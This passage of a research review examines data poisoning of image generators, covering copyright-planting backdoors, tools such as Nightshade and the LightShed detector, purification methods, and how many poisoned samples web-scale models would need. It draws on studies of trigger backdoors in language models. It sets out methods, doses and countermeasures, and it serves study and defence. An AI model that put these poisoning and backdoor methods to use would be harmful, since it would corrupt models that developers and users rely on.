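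Wang and colleagues then kept an average of 118 poisoned pictures per target and added more clean data. The infringement rate fell from 25.2% with 5,000 clean pictures to 4.6% with 30,000 and 1.1% with 60,000, where poison made up 0.2% of the data. Even 1.1% would be enough for a lawsuit, since the painter could generate a thousand pictures and keep the closest match. But the model trained for 100 passes over the data, so it processed poisoned pictures about 11,800 times. Developers usually make far fewer passes over a large collection.

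An attacker also can't count on every picture entering the training set. With 10,000 clean pictures, 36 poisoned ones still produced copies at a rate of 3.7%, while six produced none.

The threshold of 0.5 is debatable. As a check, the group scored a generated picture against an original from Getty's lawsuit against Stability AI and got 0.47. They took this as support for their threshold, though the pair falls below it and so would not count as infringement. The threshold may be too low for the Pokémon set, whose pictures scored 0.486 on average against their closest match among the other clean pictures, so some "copies" may simply be similar-looking Pokémon. The Midjourney results are more trustworthy, because the test with six poisoned pictures produced no false alarms.

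Two later papers reran the attack and got very different results. *CopyrightShield* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used it as a baseline for a defence, and *ME* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) sought to improve it. The table gives the infringement rates for undefended models.

| Study | Target | 5% poison | 10% poison | 15% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Pokémon | 9.1% | 32.9% | 37.3% |
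| Yang and colleagues | Pokémon | 6.6% | 14.6% | 16.2% |
| Guo and colleagues | Pokémon | 59.3% | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Midjourney | 17.1% | 47.6% | 55.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | Midjourney | 20.8% | 29.8% | 36.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | Midjourney | 46.5% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

The two later papers share three authors, yet their Pokémon rates at 10% poison differ more than fourfold. Differences in the clean data and the choice of targets may explain part of the gap. In all three studies, the attack worked on small training sets and worked better with more poison, but none of the individual rates is a reliable forecast.

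Yang and colleagues also tried putting several elements into each poisoned picture. One version filtered three elements so that only fine detail such as edges remained, which kept the similarity to the original below the threshold. With six poisoned pictures among 500 clean ones, this version had a 12.7% success rate, while the original method failed completely. Another version, with two unfiltered elements per picture, did better with 59 poisoned pictures (84%) than with 118 (68%), which suggests the results vary a lot from run to run.

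Many pictures make poor targets. Yang and colleagues had little success with emoji, characters from the Naruto cartoons and photographs of birds. Some elements were too large to hide in another scene, and others were too small for the model to learn. An attacker with a large catalogue can choose a suitable picture, but a painter with only one valuable work may be unable to use the attack.

### Are stronger models easier to attack?

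Wang and colleagues claim in their paper's title that stronger diffusion models are easier to backdoor, generalizing from five versions of Stable Diffusion. At 10% poison, the infringement rate for Midjourney targets rose steadily from 18.1% with version 1.1 to 47.6% with version 1.4, and the rate for Pokémon targets rose from 8.6% to 32.9%. Both rates fell slightly with version 1.5, to 45.5% and 31.4%. The group cites a separate evaluation that found version 1.5 slightly weaker than 1.4.

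Their explanation is that a stronger model is better at combining several things named in one prompt, which the attack requires. A further experiment supports this. The group cut up a few unrelated pictures in the same way and added the pieces to the training data, to give the model practice in assembling a picture from its parts. The Pokémon rate doubled to 66.3% with six practice pictures, and the Midjourney rate rose to 70.2% with four.

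However, the five versions are a narrow basis for a claim about diffusion models in general. They share a design and differ mainly in how much further training they received, so the trend could reflect some other effect of that training. The group did not test SDXL or any newer design. The logo attack, which doesn't depend on combining elements, worked slightly less well on FLUX than on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Models that follow long prompts more faithfully are plausibly easier to attack with SilentBadDiffusion, but the evidence comes from models that are now several generations old.

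### Memorised pieces and memorised pictures

Even without an attack, a diffusion model can reproduce a picture that appears many times in its training data. In such cases the data contain the whole work, and removing duplicates can prevent much of the copying.

SilentBadDiffusion uses the same tendency on a smaller scale. With 118 poisoned pictures and about five elements, each element appears in roughly 24 pictures. The model memorises the lighthouse and the boat separately, and the trigger prompt makes it combine them. A search for duplicate pictures would find none, because every scene is different.

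Guo and colleagues investigated how the pieces end up in the right places and found that a model memorises an element's position along with its appearance when the same words and features repeatedly appear together. When they rotated the training pictures in one direction, the outputs rotated too. When they varied the orientation but kept the words the same, the model no longer memorised the element. This suggests that a developer might weaken the attack by randomly rotating or shifting pictures during training.

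A whole copyrighted picture can also be hidden in training data. In *Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) use a search like Nightshade's to give a harmless picture the features of a copyrighted one, but they aim to make the model reproduce the copyrighted picture. In one test, they taught an image generator a new word using three or four disguised pictures. When prompted with that word, the model drew Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, although none of the disguised pictures looked like it.

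The main tests trained only on disguised pictures, so they don't show what a few disguises would do in a large collection. To detect disguises, Lu and colleagues propose searching for pictures with suspiciously similar features, then running each suspect through the model's encoder and decoder. Because the decoder works only from the features, its output should reveal the hidden work. This check wouldn't help against SilentBadDiffusion, which leaves its pieces visible.

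### Tracing an output to its pieces

CopyrightShield, the defence by Guo and colleagues, starts from an infringing output, estimates how strongly each training picture pushed the model towards the copied features, and flags those with high estimates. In the Midjourney test at 10% poison, it found 57% of the poisoned pictures, and 88% of the pictures it flagged were poisoned, which implies a false positive rate of about 0.8%. On the Pokémon set, it found 60% of the poisoned pictures, with a false positive rate of about 2%.

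The developer then retrains the model with a penalty for learning the flagged features. This cut the infringement rate from 51.9% to 21.7% for Midjourney targets and from 65.0% to 30.5% for Pokémon. At the reduced rates, a painter who needs only one good copy would still get it easily. The method also requires an infringing output to start from, so it is more useful after a complaint than before a release.

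*Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a test for finished models that requires neither the training data nor the prompts. The test estimates how much a model's output would change if a given work were added to the training data or removed from it. This could help establish that the model has learned the work, but a developer accused of infringement would also want to know where the model learned it. Tracing the output to a set of seaside fragments in odd settings, all from the claimant's websites, could give the developer its best evidence.

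### What such an output would prove in court

In the United States, someone who claims copying must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) describes one version of the similarity test, under which an ordinary, reasonable audience must find the two works similar in their "total concept and feel". An SSCD score does not settle whether they would. Copyright protects expression, not ideas, so a new picture of a lighthouse, a boat and a cat in a raincoat doesn't infringe merely because the painter combined them first. But a successful attack reproduces the painter's own lighthouse and boat in much the same arrangement, which could well be enough to infringe.

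Access is harder for the painter to prove. Lu and colleagues note that a US court let *Andersen v. Stability AI* proceed because the artists' pictures were in LAION-5B. Only pieces of the painter's scene are in the training data, but Lu and colleagues argue that access should include this kind of indirect exposure. Cohen's mathematical model of copyright has a similar rule, under which a dataset gives access to a work if anything in it "stems from" that work, as the lighthouse among the sand dunes plainly does.

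But the painter has to point out the pieces to rely on them. The developer would then ask why 118 pictures, each with a fragment of the same painting, appeared online with captions that match the painter's prompt. If the painter does not mention the pieces, the developer can answer that the painting was never in the data.

Proof of training can matter a great deal, as a recent European case illustrates. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice considered a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google. He found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles, and treated the questions about training as inadmissible. The opinion concerns press articles and does not bind the court, but a painter whose only evidence was a suspicious output might meet the same objection.

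#### When the claimant planted the data

Cohen notes that US law generally imposes strict liability for copyright infringement, so a developer can be liable without knowing about the copying. But some legal scholars, drawing on earlier court decisions, argue that liability requires "some element of volition or causation". The painter cut up the picture, wrote the captions, put them where a crawler would find them and typed the prompt, while the developer trained on pictures without checking them closely.

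The developer could also argue that the painter consented to the copying by offering the pieces to crawlers, or that a court should not reward someone who set a trap. These defences look strong if the scheme is exposed, but the developer has to prove who planted the pictures, and a careful attacker would publish them under other names.

Cohen's standard for blame doesn't cover this case well, because it depends on what a person does with the model and not on who supplied the training data. Users are blameless under the standard if they would be very unlikely to copy a work with a model whose training data excluded everything that stems from that work. The painter, as a user, would probably meet this condition, because Wang and colleagues found that an unpoisoned Stable Diffusion did not reproduce the sample targets they tried, even from prompts optimised to make it do so. Cohen presents the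 standard as a mathematical framework, not as a statement of who would be liable under existing law.

The same work shows why differential privacy, a way of training that strictly limits the influence of any one example, may fail as a technical guarantee. Cohen proves that it can protect blameless users from copying if at most one item in the dataset derives from each copyrighted work. A hundred fragments of one painting break that condition, and a developer who doesn't recognise the fragments can't tell that it has been broken.

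The possible reward for a single picture is also modest. For works registered in time, US courts can usually award $750 to $30,000 per work without proof of loss. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer had no reason to suspect they were infringing. A developer deceived by planted data would have a good case for a low award, and the lawsuit could easily cost the painter more than the court awarded. A settlement might still be profitable, especially if the painter threatened to publicise the copies.

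Large rights holders have less need for such a scheme because they can sue over pictures they say developers actually used. According to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*, the photography company Evox accuses Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of training on at least 100,000 of its car photographs. But even genuine claims can fail. Getty lost on copyright in the High Court, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* describes Getty's appeal to the Court of Appeal.

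A developer would be in a weaker position if someone other than the copyright owner planted the pieces. A competitor could cut up a film studio's poster, wait for the developer to train on the pieces, and then publish the prompt. The studio would have done nothing wrong, so the developer could not defend itself by blaming the studio. It would have to find the competitor and try to recover its losses from them.

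## The case that poisons can be spotted and stripped from images

The Chicago group gives Nightshade and Glaze away so that every artist can use them, but companies training image generators can use them too. A company can run Nightshade on as many ordinary pictures as it likes, compare each one before and after, and train a network to recognise the difference. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) did this in *LightShed*. They report that their tool, also called LightShed, detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures, raised no false alarms on clean ones, and could then remove the poison.

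Many artists have a stake in whether this works. According to the LightShed project page, Glaze and Nightshade have been downloaded more than 8.8 million times combined. But the argument applies only to poisons that perturb the image. Other poisons, such as a cat with a dog's caption, a kitchen with a branded mug or a desert with someone else's lighthouse, contain no hidden pattern to remove.

### How LightShed finds the pattern and subtracts it

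Subtracting a clean photograph of a dog from a copy treated with Nightshade leaves only the perturbation. Foerster and colleagues made such pairs from LAION-Aesthetic pictures to train LightShed's autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a smaller set of numbers and expands it again. The autoencoder receives the treated photograph but must output only the perturbation, so it learns to drop the dog and keep the faint pattern on top of it. If the photograph is clean, the correct output is a blank map.

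To decide whether a picture is poisoned, LightShed measures how varied this map is. As Martin and colleagues describe it, the measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the map's pixels that have the value i. A blank map has only one value, so its entropy is zero. The default limit is about 0.07, which is very low. A map that is blank except for 1% of its pixels, all with the same value, has an entropy of 0.08 bits. When a map's entropy exceeds the limit, LightShed subtracts the map from the picture, and the result should be close to the artist's original.

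At the reported rate, LightShed misses one Nightshade picture in 5,000. The false positive rate of zero calls for more caution, because it depends on the number and variety of clean pictures tested. A detector that raises no false alarms on 1,000 clean pictures could still wrongly flag up to about 0.3% of clean pictures overall.

Martin and colleagues tested the finished tool on more unusual images. They took the noise that Nightshade, Glaze and the two combined add to pictures, along with three kinds of random noise, and laid each over a clean picture in 48 ways, using six mask patterns at eight strengths.

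| Noise added to the picture | Versions that LightShed flagged, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| From Nightshade | 45 |
| From Glaze | 24 |
| From Nightshade, then Glaze | 48 |
| Random | 37 |
| Random, enlarged twofold | 20 |
| Random, enlarged fourfold | 0 |

The masks hid or weakened much of the noise, so these figures are not detection rates for whole artworks. The Glaze figure is especially doubtful because Martin and colleagues also write that LightShed detected Glaze noise in nearly all cases. But among the first three rows, the combination of Nightshade and Glaze left the strongest trace, which is bad news for artists who follow the developers' advice to apply Nightshade and then Glaze.

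The 37 flagged versions with plain random noise contained no poison. This suggests that LightShed could mistake grainy photographs or poor scans for poisoned pictures, which a test on clean, attractive pictures might not reveal. Such a mistake matters less if the developer cleans the picture instead of discarding it, because the picture would probably lose only some grain.

LightShed's ability to handle unfamiliar tools is harder to judge. Foerster and colleagues report that a single trained model generalises across perturbation techniques when recognising poisoned pictures. Yet LightShed never flagged the random noise enlarged fourfold, which Martin and colleagues attribute to how little this noise resembles its training data. The result shows that LightShed can miss an unfamiliar kind of disturbance, but not that it would miss an unknown poison, because enlarged noise isn't a working poison.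 If a saboteur writes a private poison, developers have no examples of it to train on.

#### Training on the cleaned pictures

A cleaner should be judged by what a model learns from the images it has cleaned. The University of Cambridge announcement describes LightShed's cleaned images as "usable again" for training. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026), a later study that shares an author with LightShed, found a much worse result on pictures protected with one tool, Mist. The study used the trained model that LightShed's makers supplied for Mist-protected images.

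They used textual inversion, a light form of fine-tuning that leaves the generator unchanged and learns a single new word from a few pictures. They divided 100 photographs of cats into groups of five and trained one word on each group. Fifteen people compared the resulting images of cats with images from a word learned on clean photographs, and preferred the clean version to LightShed's more than 85% of the time, both for picture quality and for how well it showed a cat.

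Oddly, the same people showed no significant preference for the clean version over one learned from uncleaned, Mist-protected photographs. LightShed may therefore have done more visible harm than the poison it was removing. With only about 20 pairs of pictures per treatment, the study could reliably detect only large differences, so it may have missed some damage from Mist.

The result counts against LightShed as an all-purpose cleaner, but it is weaker evidence about how well LightShed works against Nightshade. Pleimling and colleagues tested neither Nightshade nor a model trained on a large collection. A model that learns a word from five pictures can also learn any blemishes the cleaner leaves in them. Someone training a large generator on millions of pictures only needs to weaken the poison enough that the features of the poisoned dog pictures no longer consistently resemble a cat's.

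### Why the perturbations are recognisable

Nightshade computes a different perturbation for every picture, but the perturbations share a common fingerprint because the program always runs the same kind of search under the same limits. Hanna Foerster, LightShed's lead author, explains in Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?* that "it's still the same process that is applied".

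*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows how the search used to create some other poisons can leave a mark. Those poisons cap the change to each pixel, and the search does best by using as much of that allowance as possible everywhere, so most pixels end up close to the maximum change in one direction or the other. A histogram of the changes has two peaks, whereas ordinary errors cluster around zero. Nightshade limits the change with LPIPS, which judges the picture as a whole, so its changes need not have two peaks. Even so, a search that pushes against a fixed limit tends to produce regular results.

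Martin and colleagues separated pictures into frequencies to look for regularities in how Nightshade and Glaze alter them. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and shade, and high frequencies carry fine texture. Edges and shading in a picture of a cube, for example, produce bright spokes in a plot of its frequencies. The changes from Nightshade and Glaze followed the spokes, whereas random noise would spread evenly over the plot. Nightshade strengthened the low frequencies more than Glaze did and added a sharper burst of very fine detail.

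A perturbation that follows the picture's structure is harder for people to notice but easier to detect by machine, because a network trained on enough examples can predict from the picture where the changes are likely to be. In LightShed's encoder, the second and third layers responded most strongly to treated pictures, while the fourth and fifth hardly responded. Early layers typically respond to edges and textures and later ones to larger forms, so LightShed seems to detect a kind of texture. That would explain why it works whatever the picture shows.

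Another part of the analysis is less convincing. Martin and colleagues tried to find which areas the perturbation depends on by blacking out one patch of the clean picture at a time and measuring how much the result differed from the treated picture. Because the perturbation is faint, this difference mostly reflects how bright the blacked-out patch was. The resulting maps for Nightshade and Glaze were nearly identical on a simple cube, and they acknowledge that lighting dominated the maps. The frequency plots are better evidence, though they too come from a small number of pictures.

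A toolmaker could try to hide the pattern by adding randomness, because many different perturbations can produce the same features in the image encoder. But random changes that don't help the poison still use up some of the visible change that artists will tolerate. According to Fast Company Middle East, Foerster's group reached a similar conclusion, that poisons random enough to stop LightShed could make the picture unrecognisable to people.

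### Compression, added noise and ordinary editing models

Some cleaning methods need no examples of the poison. JPEG compression takes the least compute. It discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and much of the perturbation with it. Styborski and colleagues tested it with textual inversion on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using pictures of 101 objects and six poisons. They scored how closely the generated objects resembled the real ones, where higher is closer. The last column shows the poison most like Nightshade. Both move a picture's features towards those of an unrelated picture.

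| Treatment | Clean pictures | Average of six poisons | Poison aimed at the image encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Adding noise and redrawing with Stable Diffusion | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| PDMPure, another diffusion-based cleaner | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| JPEG compression | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Training only on very noisy versions | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| JPEG compression and very noisy versions | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
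| Full method | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Compression alone recovered about two-thirds of the score lost to poisoning and outperformed both of the slower cleaners that redraw pictures with a diffusion model. The full method restored the score to the level reached with clean pictures. It compresses each picture, trains only on versions with a lot of added noise, and ignores errors outside the object's outline. Training on very noisy versions helps because most of these poisons do their damage when the model has only a little noise to remove.

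A company training a general image generator could not copy this method directly, because the generator must also learn to remove small amounts of noise in order to draw fine detail. Restricting training to very noisy versions of the images also did almost nothing by itself against the encoder poison, probably because that poison alters the features before the training program adds noise. The images were also severely compressed, at a quality setting of 25, and a model trained entirely on such pictures might learn to draw compression marks. Textual inversion largely avoids this danger because it leaves the generator unchanged.

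*How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026), which tests protections against style imitation, uses a milder quality setting of 75. It also uses noisy upscaling, the most effective of the cleaners that Honig and colleagues compared. This method adds random noise to a picture and then enlarges it with a Stable Diffusion upscaling model. That model was trained on noisy pictures, so it removes the added noise and much of the perturbation with it. Without the added noise, it leaves the perturbation in place.

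Martin and colleagues, summarising earlier work, say that noisy upscaling cleans flat, smoothly shaded pictures better than heavily textured ones. A cartoonist may therefore get less protection than a painter with rough brushwork. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Honig and colleagues tested Glaze 2.0 at its highest setting on work by one cartoonist, nulevoy, but did not repeat their full user study.

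By 2026, people could also clean a picture by asking an ordinary image-editing model to "denoise" it. Pleimling and colleagues tried this on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results. Without cleaning, Van Gogh was among a classifier's top three predictions for 1.3% of the generated pictures. This rose to 48.2% after cleaning with INSIGHT, a specialised tool, and 74.6% with FLUX, a general image model. Even with FLUX, Van Gogh was the top prediction for only 4.1% of the pictures, so the imitation was recognisable but not especially close.

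OpenAI's GPT-4o did even better in the cat test. Raters found its cats more convincing than those learned from clean photographs in over 80% of comparisons. This is partly because GPT-4o improves pictures as it redraws them, so the comparison measures more than poison removal.

All these tests of compression, noisy upscaling and image-editing models used some form of fine-tuning on a small group of pictures. They are strong evidence that an imitator can get around Glaze or Mist. They are less direct evidence against Nightshade, because none of them poisoned a concept in a large training set, cleaned the pictures, and then measured the trained model's output.

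### Whether new versions can stay ahead

The Chicago group can change its programs when someone breaks them, as it has before. In 2023, a cleaner called IMPRESS searched for an image that resembled the protected one but stayed the same when an encoder compressed it and a decoder rebuilt it. The Glaze team obtained the IMPRESS code from its developers and published *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023). According to Martin and colleagues, follow-up work argued that IMPRESS did less well against carefully tuned protection and under realistic conditions.

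The Glaze team responded to the next attack, noisy upscaling, with Glaze 2.1, and objected that such cleaning lowers the quality of the picture. *GLEAN* (2024) then trained a new cleaner on pictures from Glaze 2.1 and reported promising results. LightShed's makers warned the toolmakers about the weaknesses they had found, and a new version of Nightshade could presumably change its fingerprint. But a developer could download that version, make new pairs of clean and poisoned images, and retrain the detector.

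Time favours the developer because an artist cannot update a picture that a company has already copied. Pleimling and colleagues point out that the artist has only one chance to protect an image. But the poison needs to go undetected only once, before a training run, and a developer who discovers it later has to go back to an earlier version of the model. A cautious developer could hold new pictures back until its detector covers the latest release of Nightshade, though it would then be training on slightly older data.

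Updating a protection helps less against general cleaners, because they don't rely on a particular fingerprint that the update could change. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) notes that someone can train such a cleaner on public, unprotected pictures without knowing how the protection works.

Toolmakers can instead design a perturbation to survive cleaning. Pleimling and colleagues tried this for UnGANable, a program that protects photographs of faces from manipulation, by running their cleaner at every step of its search. The new protection survived on about three of the 17 photographs they had previously cleaned. A similar change to SIREN, which marks pictures so that owners can trace their use, failed completely.

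*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) presents AntiPure, a perturbation meant to survive diffusion-based cleaning. In a test on photographs of faces, the generated faces scored 0.55 for similarity to the real person, where lower is better. This was a modest improvement over the 0.61 scored with an older protection called PhotoGuard.

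*BlurGuard* (2025) reports a stronger result from putting little of the perturbation into fine detail, which most cleaners attack. It held up against seven cleaners that readily defeated the other protections in the comparison, and cleaning sometimes made it more effective. The enlarged random noise that LightShed never flagged was also coarser than ordinary noise, so broad, smooth changes may be promising for poisons too. However, BlurGuard's tests covered editing a protected picture, not training a model on it. Smooth changes can also have weaknesses. Pleimling and colleagues destroyed VINE, a watermark that relies on low frequencies, by cropping 0.7% of the picture.

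### Clean the picture or leave it out?

Defenders of Nightshade also reply that cleaning billions of pictures costs money. Styborski and colleagues call diffusion-based cleaning time-consuming because a developer has to run it on the whole collection, and Pleimling and colleagues could afford GPT-4o for only some of their pictures. If a cleaner takes two seconds per picture on a graphics card that rents for $2 an hour, cleaning a collection the size of MONET would take about 58,000 hours and cost around $115,000. That would be a serious expense for a university group but a minor one for a large company.

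A developer would pay much less by screening the collection first and cleaning only the pictures flagged as poisoned. If a network like LightShed's can check 50 pictures a second on the same card, the screening would cost about $1,200. LightShed's makers release their code only on request and for research, but they have published the method, so a company could build its own version. Cost therefore does little to deter developers unless detection fails and they have to clean every picture.

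LightShed weakens the remaining defence of poisoning, which is that a developer who detects the poison may skip the picture, the "do not train" effect that Shan and colleagues describe. If the cleaning works, the developer can use the picture without the risk, and the artist has spent time and accepted visible marks for nothing.

Many developers might still skip cleaning and drop flagged images instead. MONET's makers kept fewer than 4% of the pairs they started with, and a developer with that much to choose from loses little by dropping a flagged dog photograph. Dropping it is also simpler than checking whether the cleaning worked. Cleaning a flagged picture may even create awkward evidence that the developer used it despite a sign that the owner objected.

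An imitator who wants one illustrator's style can't substitute other people's pictures, and neither can a company that needs a rare subject or unusually good artwork. They have the strongest reason to clean poisoned pictures, and the artists whose work they want have the most to lose. A detectable poison may still lead a trainer to leave an ordinary photograph out of a huge collection, but it gives a distinctive portfolio little protection once there is a good tool for removing the poison.

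## How many poisoned images would a web-scale model need?

An imperfect filter can still protect a model if it leaves fewer poisoned images in the training set than the attack needs. Shan and colleagues put that number at about a hundred, but they did not measure it on a model trained from scratch on web-scale data. Their results suggest that poisoning one concept in a collection of 600 million image-text pairs would take from about a thousand to several hundred thousand images, depending on the concept.

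### Where the figure of a hundred comes from

The group tested Nightshade on one small model trained from scratch on a million image-text pairs, and on three already trained models that they trained further on 100,000 pairs each, or 50,000 according to the paper's appendix. Training the small model took eight days on a high-end graphics card. At the same speed, training on 600 million pairs would take about 13 years on that card.

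An update of 100,000 random pairs contains few examples of most concepts. In LAION-Aesthetic, "dragon" and its related words account for 0.104% of the pairs, so such an update would include about 104 of them. A hundred poisoned pairs would roughly match the number of clean ones, and in an update of 50,000 they would outnumber them two to one. An update of 100,000 would include only about 12 clean pairs for "alien" but about 3,280 for "portrait".

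The experiments therefore best match the case of a company that updates an open model on a small batch of new pictures. Shan and colleagues name NovelAI, Scenario.gg and Lensa AI as companies that train public models further on data suited to their own products. But such data would probably contain far more pictures of the concepts the company cares about. A game studio's 100,000 pictures might include several thousand of dragons, so a hundred poisoned dragon pictures would be a small minority.

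Models that are already trained don't learn every kind of poison easily. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes an attack that teaches a model to add faint pixel patterns to its pictures. It worked well on a small model trained from scratch, but fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the poisoned data gave a success rate of only 2.5%, partly because the image encoder blurs such fine patterns. Nightshade avoids that problem by targeting the encoder's output, so the 2.5% figure doesn't apply to it. Still, the result shows that the amount of poisoned data needed when a model is updated depends on what the poison has to teach.

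### Two per cent of the related clean data

Shan and colleagues added increasing numbers of clean pairs about a concept to the small model's training data and measured how many Nightshade pairs they needed for a 90% success rate. That number rose linearly with the number of clean pairs, and averaged 2% of it.

If this relation holds at any size, the dose for a model trained from scratch is

0.02 × (share of pairs related to the concept) × (size of the collection)

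For "dragon" in 600 million pairs, that gives 0.02 × 0.00104 × 600,000,000, or 12,480 poisoned pairs. The table shows the same calculation for other words and for a collection the size of MONET, assuming the words are equally common there.

| Concept | Related pairs in a random 100,000 | Poisoned pairs needed among 104 million | Poisoned pairs needed among 600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| alien | 12 | 250 | 1,440 |
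| anime | 36 | 750 | 4,320 |
| fantasy | 47 | 980 | 5,640 |
| dragon | 104 | 2,200 | 12,480 |
| portrait | 3,280 | 68,000 | 394,000 |

The last two columns are linear extrapolations from a model trained on about a million pairs to collections 100 and 600 times larger. The relationship may not stay linear at those sizes.

The 2% rule also fits the group's other results only loosely. The small model had an average of 2,260 related clean pairs per concept, so under the rule 45 poisoned pairs should be enough for 90% success. In the main tests, 50 pairs achieved 70% to 80%, and the small model reached 96% with 200. To reach 90%, the small model therefore probably needed poisoned pairs equal to between 2% and 9% of the related clean data. At 9%, "dragon" would need about 56,000 poisoned pairs among 600 million.

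The 2% rule does not hold for updates to a finished model. The finished models had learned a typical concept from 986,000 clean pairs, and 2% of that is nearly 20,000. If only the roughly 160 clean pairs in the update are counted, 2% is three. The attack actually worked with between 100 and 200 poisoned images. The model's earlier training therefore provided some resistance, but only about as much as 5,000 to 10,000 clean pairs would have provided in training from scratch.

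#### Can attackers supply 2%?

Getting poisoned pictures into the training data is harder than making them. At 94 seconds each, one graphics card could make 12,480 poisoned dragon pictures in about two weeks. If a crawler collects clean and poisoned dragon pictures at the same rate, attackers need about one poisoned picture online for every 50 clean ones, however much of the web it crawls. Artists in a small genre might manage that together, but they would have little chance with "portrait". For any subject, the clean pictures that people posted before Nightshade existed also raise the number of poisoned ones needed.

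Buying expired domains, the cheap method that Carlini and colleagues found, would probably not be enough by itself. If dragon images are as common on those domains as elsewhere in LAION-400M, an attacker who bought every expired domain would control 0.71% of them, well short of 2%. The attacker would do better with a subject whose images are concentrated on a few expired domains. But the attacker could not change the existing captions, and Nightshade relies on carefully chosen ones.

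### How long the damage lasts

Later training on clean pictures might repair the model if no more poisoned pairs are added. In the test mentioned earlier, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time after training on 200,000 more clean pairs, but that model had received 500 poisoned pairs, about five times the headline figure. Shan and colleagues also tested versions poisoned with 100 and 300 pairs, and the success rate fell as they added clean data.

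The 84% result also came from a test with little clean data to counteract the poison, since only about 330 of the clean pairs would have concerned the poisoned concept. If the 2% rule applied here, 500 poisoned pairs could remain effective against 25,000 related clean ones, and a developer would need about 15 million random pairs to get that many related ones. The experiment therefore shows that a modest update won't reliably remove the poison, but a web-scale update, with tens or hundreds of millions of pairs, could have a much larger effect.

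### A fixed number or a fixed share?

A larger collection makes an attack easier if the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned images, because the attacker has more places to plant them, but harder if it needs a fixed share. The 2% rule implies a fixed share for each concept, as long as the collection grows without changing its mix of subjects.

The best evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of poisoned samples comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models trained on more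 than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

The analogy to Nightshade is fairly distant. The trigger was a string that almost never appears in ordinary text, so the clean data did not counteract the poison. But a word such as "dog" appears in hundreds of thousands of clean captions, most of them paired with a picture of a dog.

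Another experiment by Souly and colleagues suggests that this difference matters. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to answer in German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Then they trained the poisoned model on about 100 German questions with English answers, and the success rate dropped below 30%. These direct counterexamples had more effect than tens of thousands of unrelated examples. The number of poisoned examples needed also depended on the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each training step, and ranged from 20 at the highest rate they tried to 90 at the lowest.

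*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attack that is closer to Nightshade because it uses no trigger. The attack plants comments in public discussions to make a language model favour one name over a rival. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference for the planted name rose by 3.0 percentage points when poison made up 0.001% of the training text, by 9.5 points at 0.01%, and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. The effect grew with each tenfold increase in poison, whereas the gibberish attack was essentially complete at a small dose. Later training to follow instructions cut the largest shift to 7.4 points.

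*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports language-model experiments in which adding clean examples to a fixed set of 600 poisoned ones could strengthen the poison's effect, but only if the clean examples were of the same kind as the poison. Related clean data weakened Nightshade's effect, which is a good reason not to apply numbers from text models to image generators.

#### Evidence from models that learn from pictures

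*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) tested CLIP-type models, not image generators. Three poisoned pairs among 3 million made such a model misclassify one chosen picture 40% of the time, and 15 among 15 million did so 20% of the time. The paper describes the larger collection as not much harder to poison, which is true if one measures the poison as a share of the data. But if only the number of poisoned pairs mattered, 15 should have succeeded at least as often as three, and they succeeded half as often. The comparison is rough because the two collections also differed in content.

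Image generators can learn something new from a few hundred pictures even when they train on billions. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) tried to find how many training pictures Stable Diffusion needs before it starts to reproduce a person's face or an artist's style. They counted the training pictures for 400 names in each of four groups, generated 1,000 pictures per name, and looked for the count at which the likeness suddenly improved.

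| Training collection | Models | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion pairs | Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| 5.85 billion pairs | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

The larger collection was about 2.5 times the size of the smaller one, but the thresholds were only 1.2 to 1.7 times as high. Verma and colleagues attribute even that increase to a different text encoder, not to the extra data. The study compares names that already differed in frequency, so it can't fully separate the effect of the number of pictures from the effects of other differences between the names. Politicians, for example, may have lower thresholds because they appear alone in their pictures about twice as often as celebrities. That fits the Chicago group's view that a model learns more from focused, consistent pictures.

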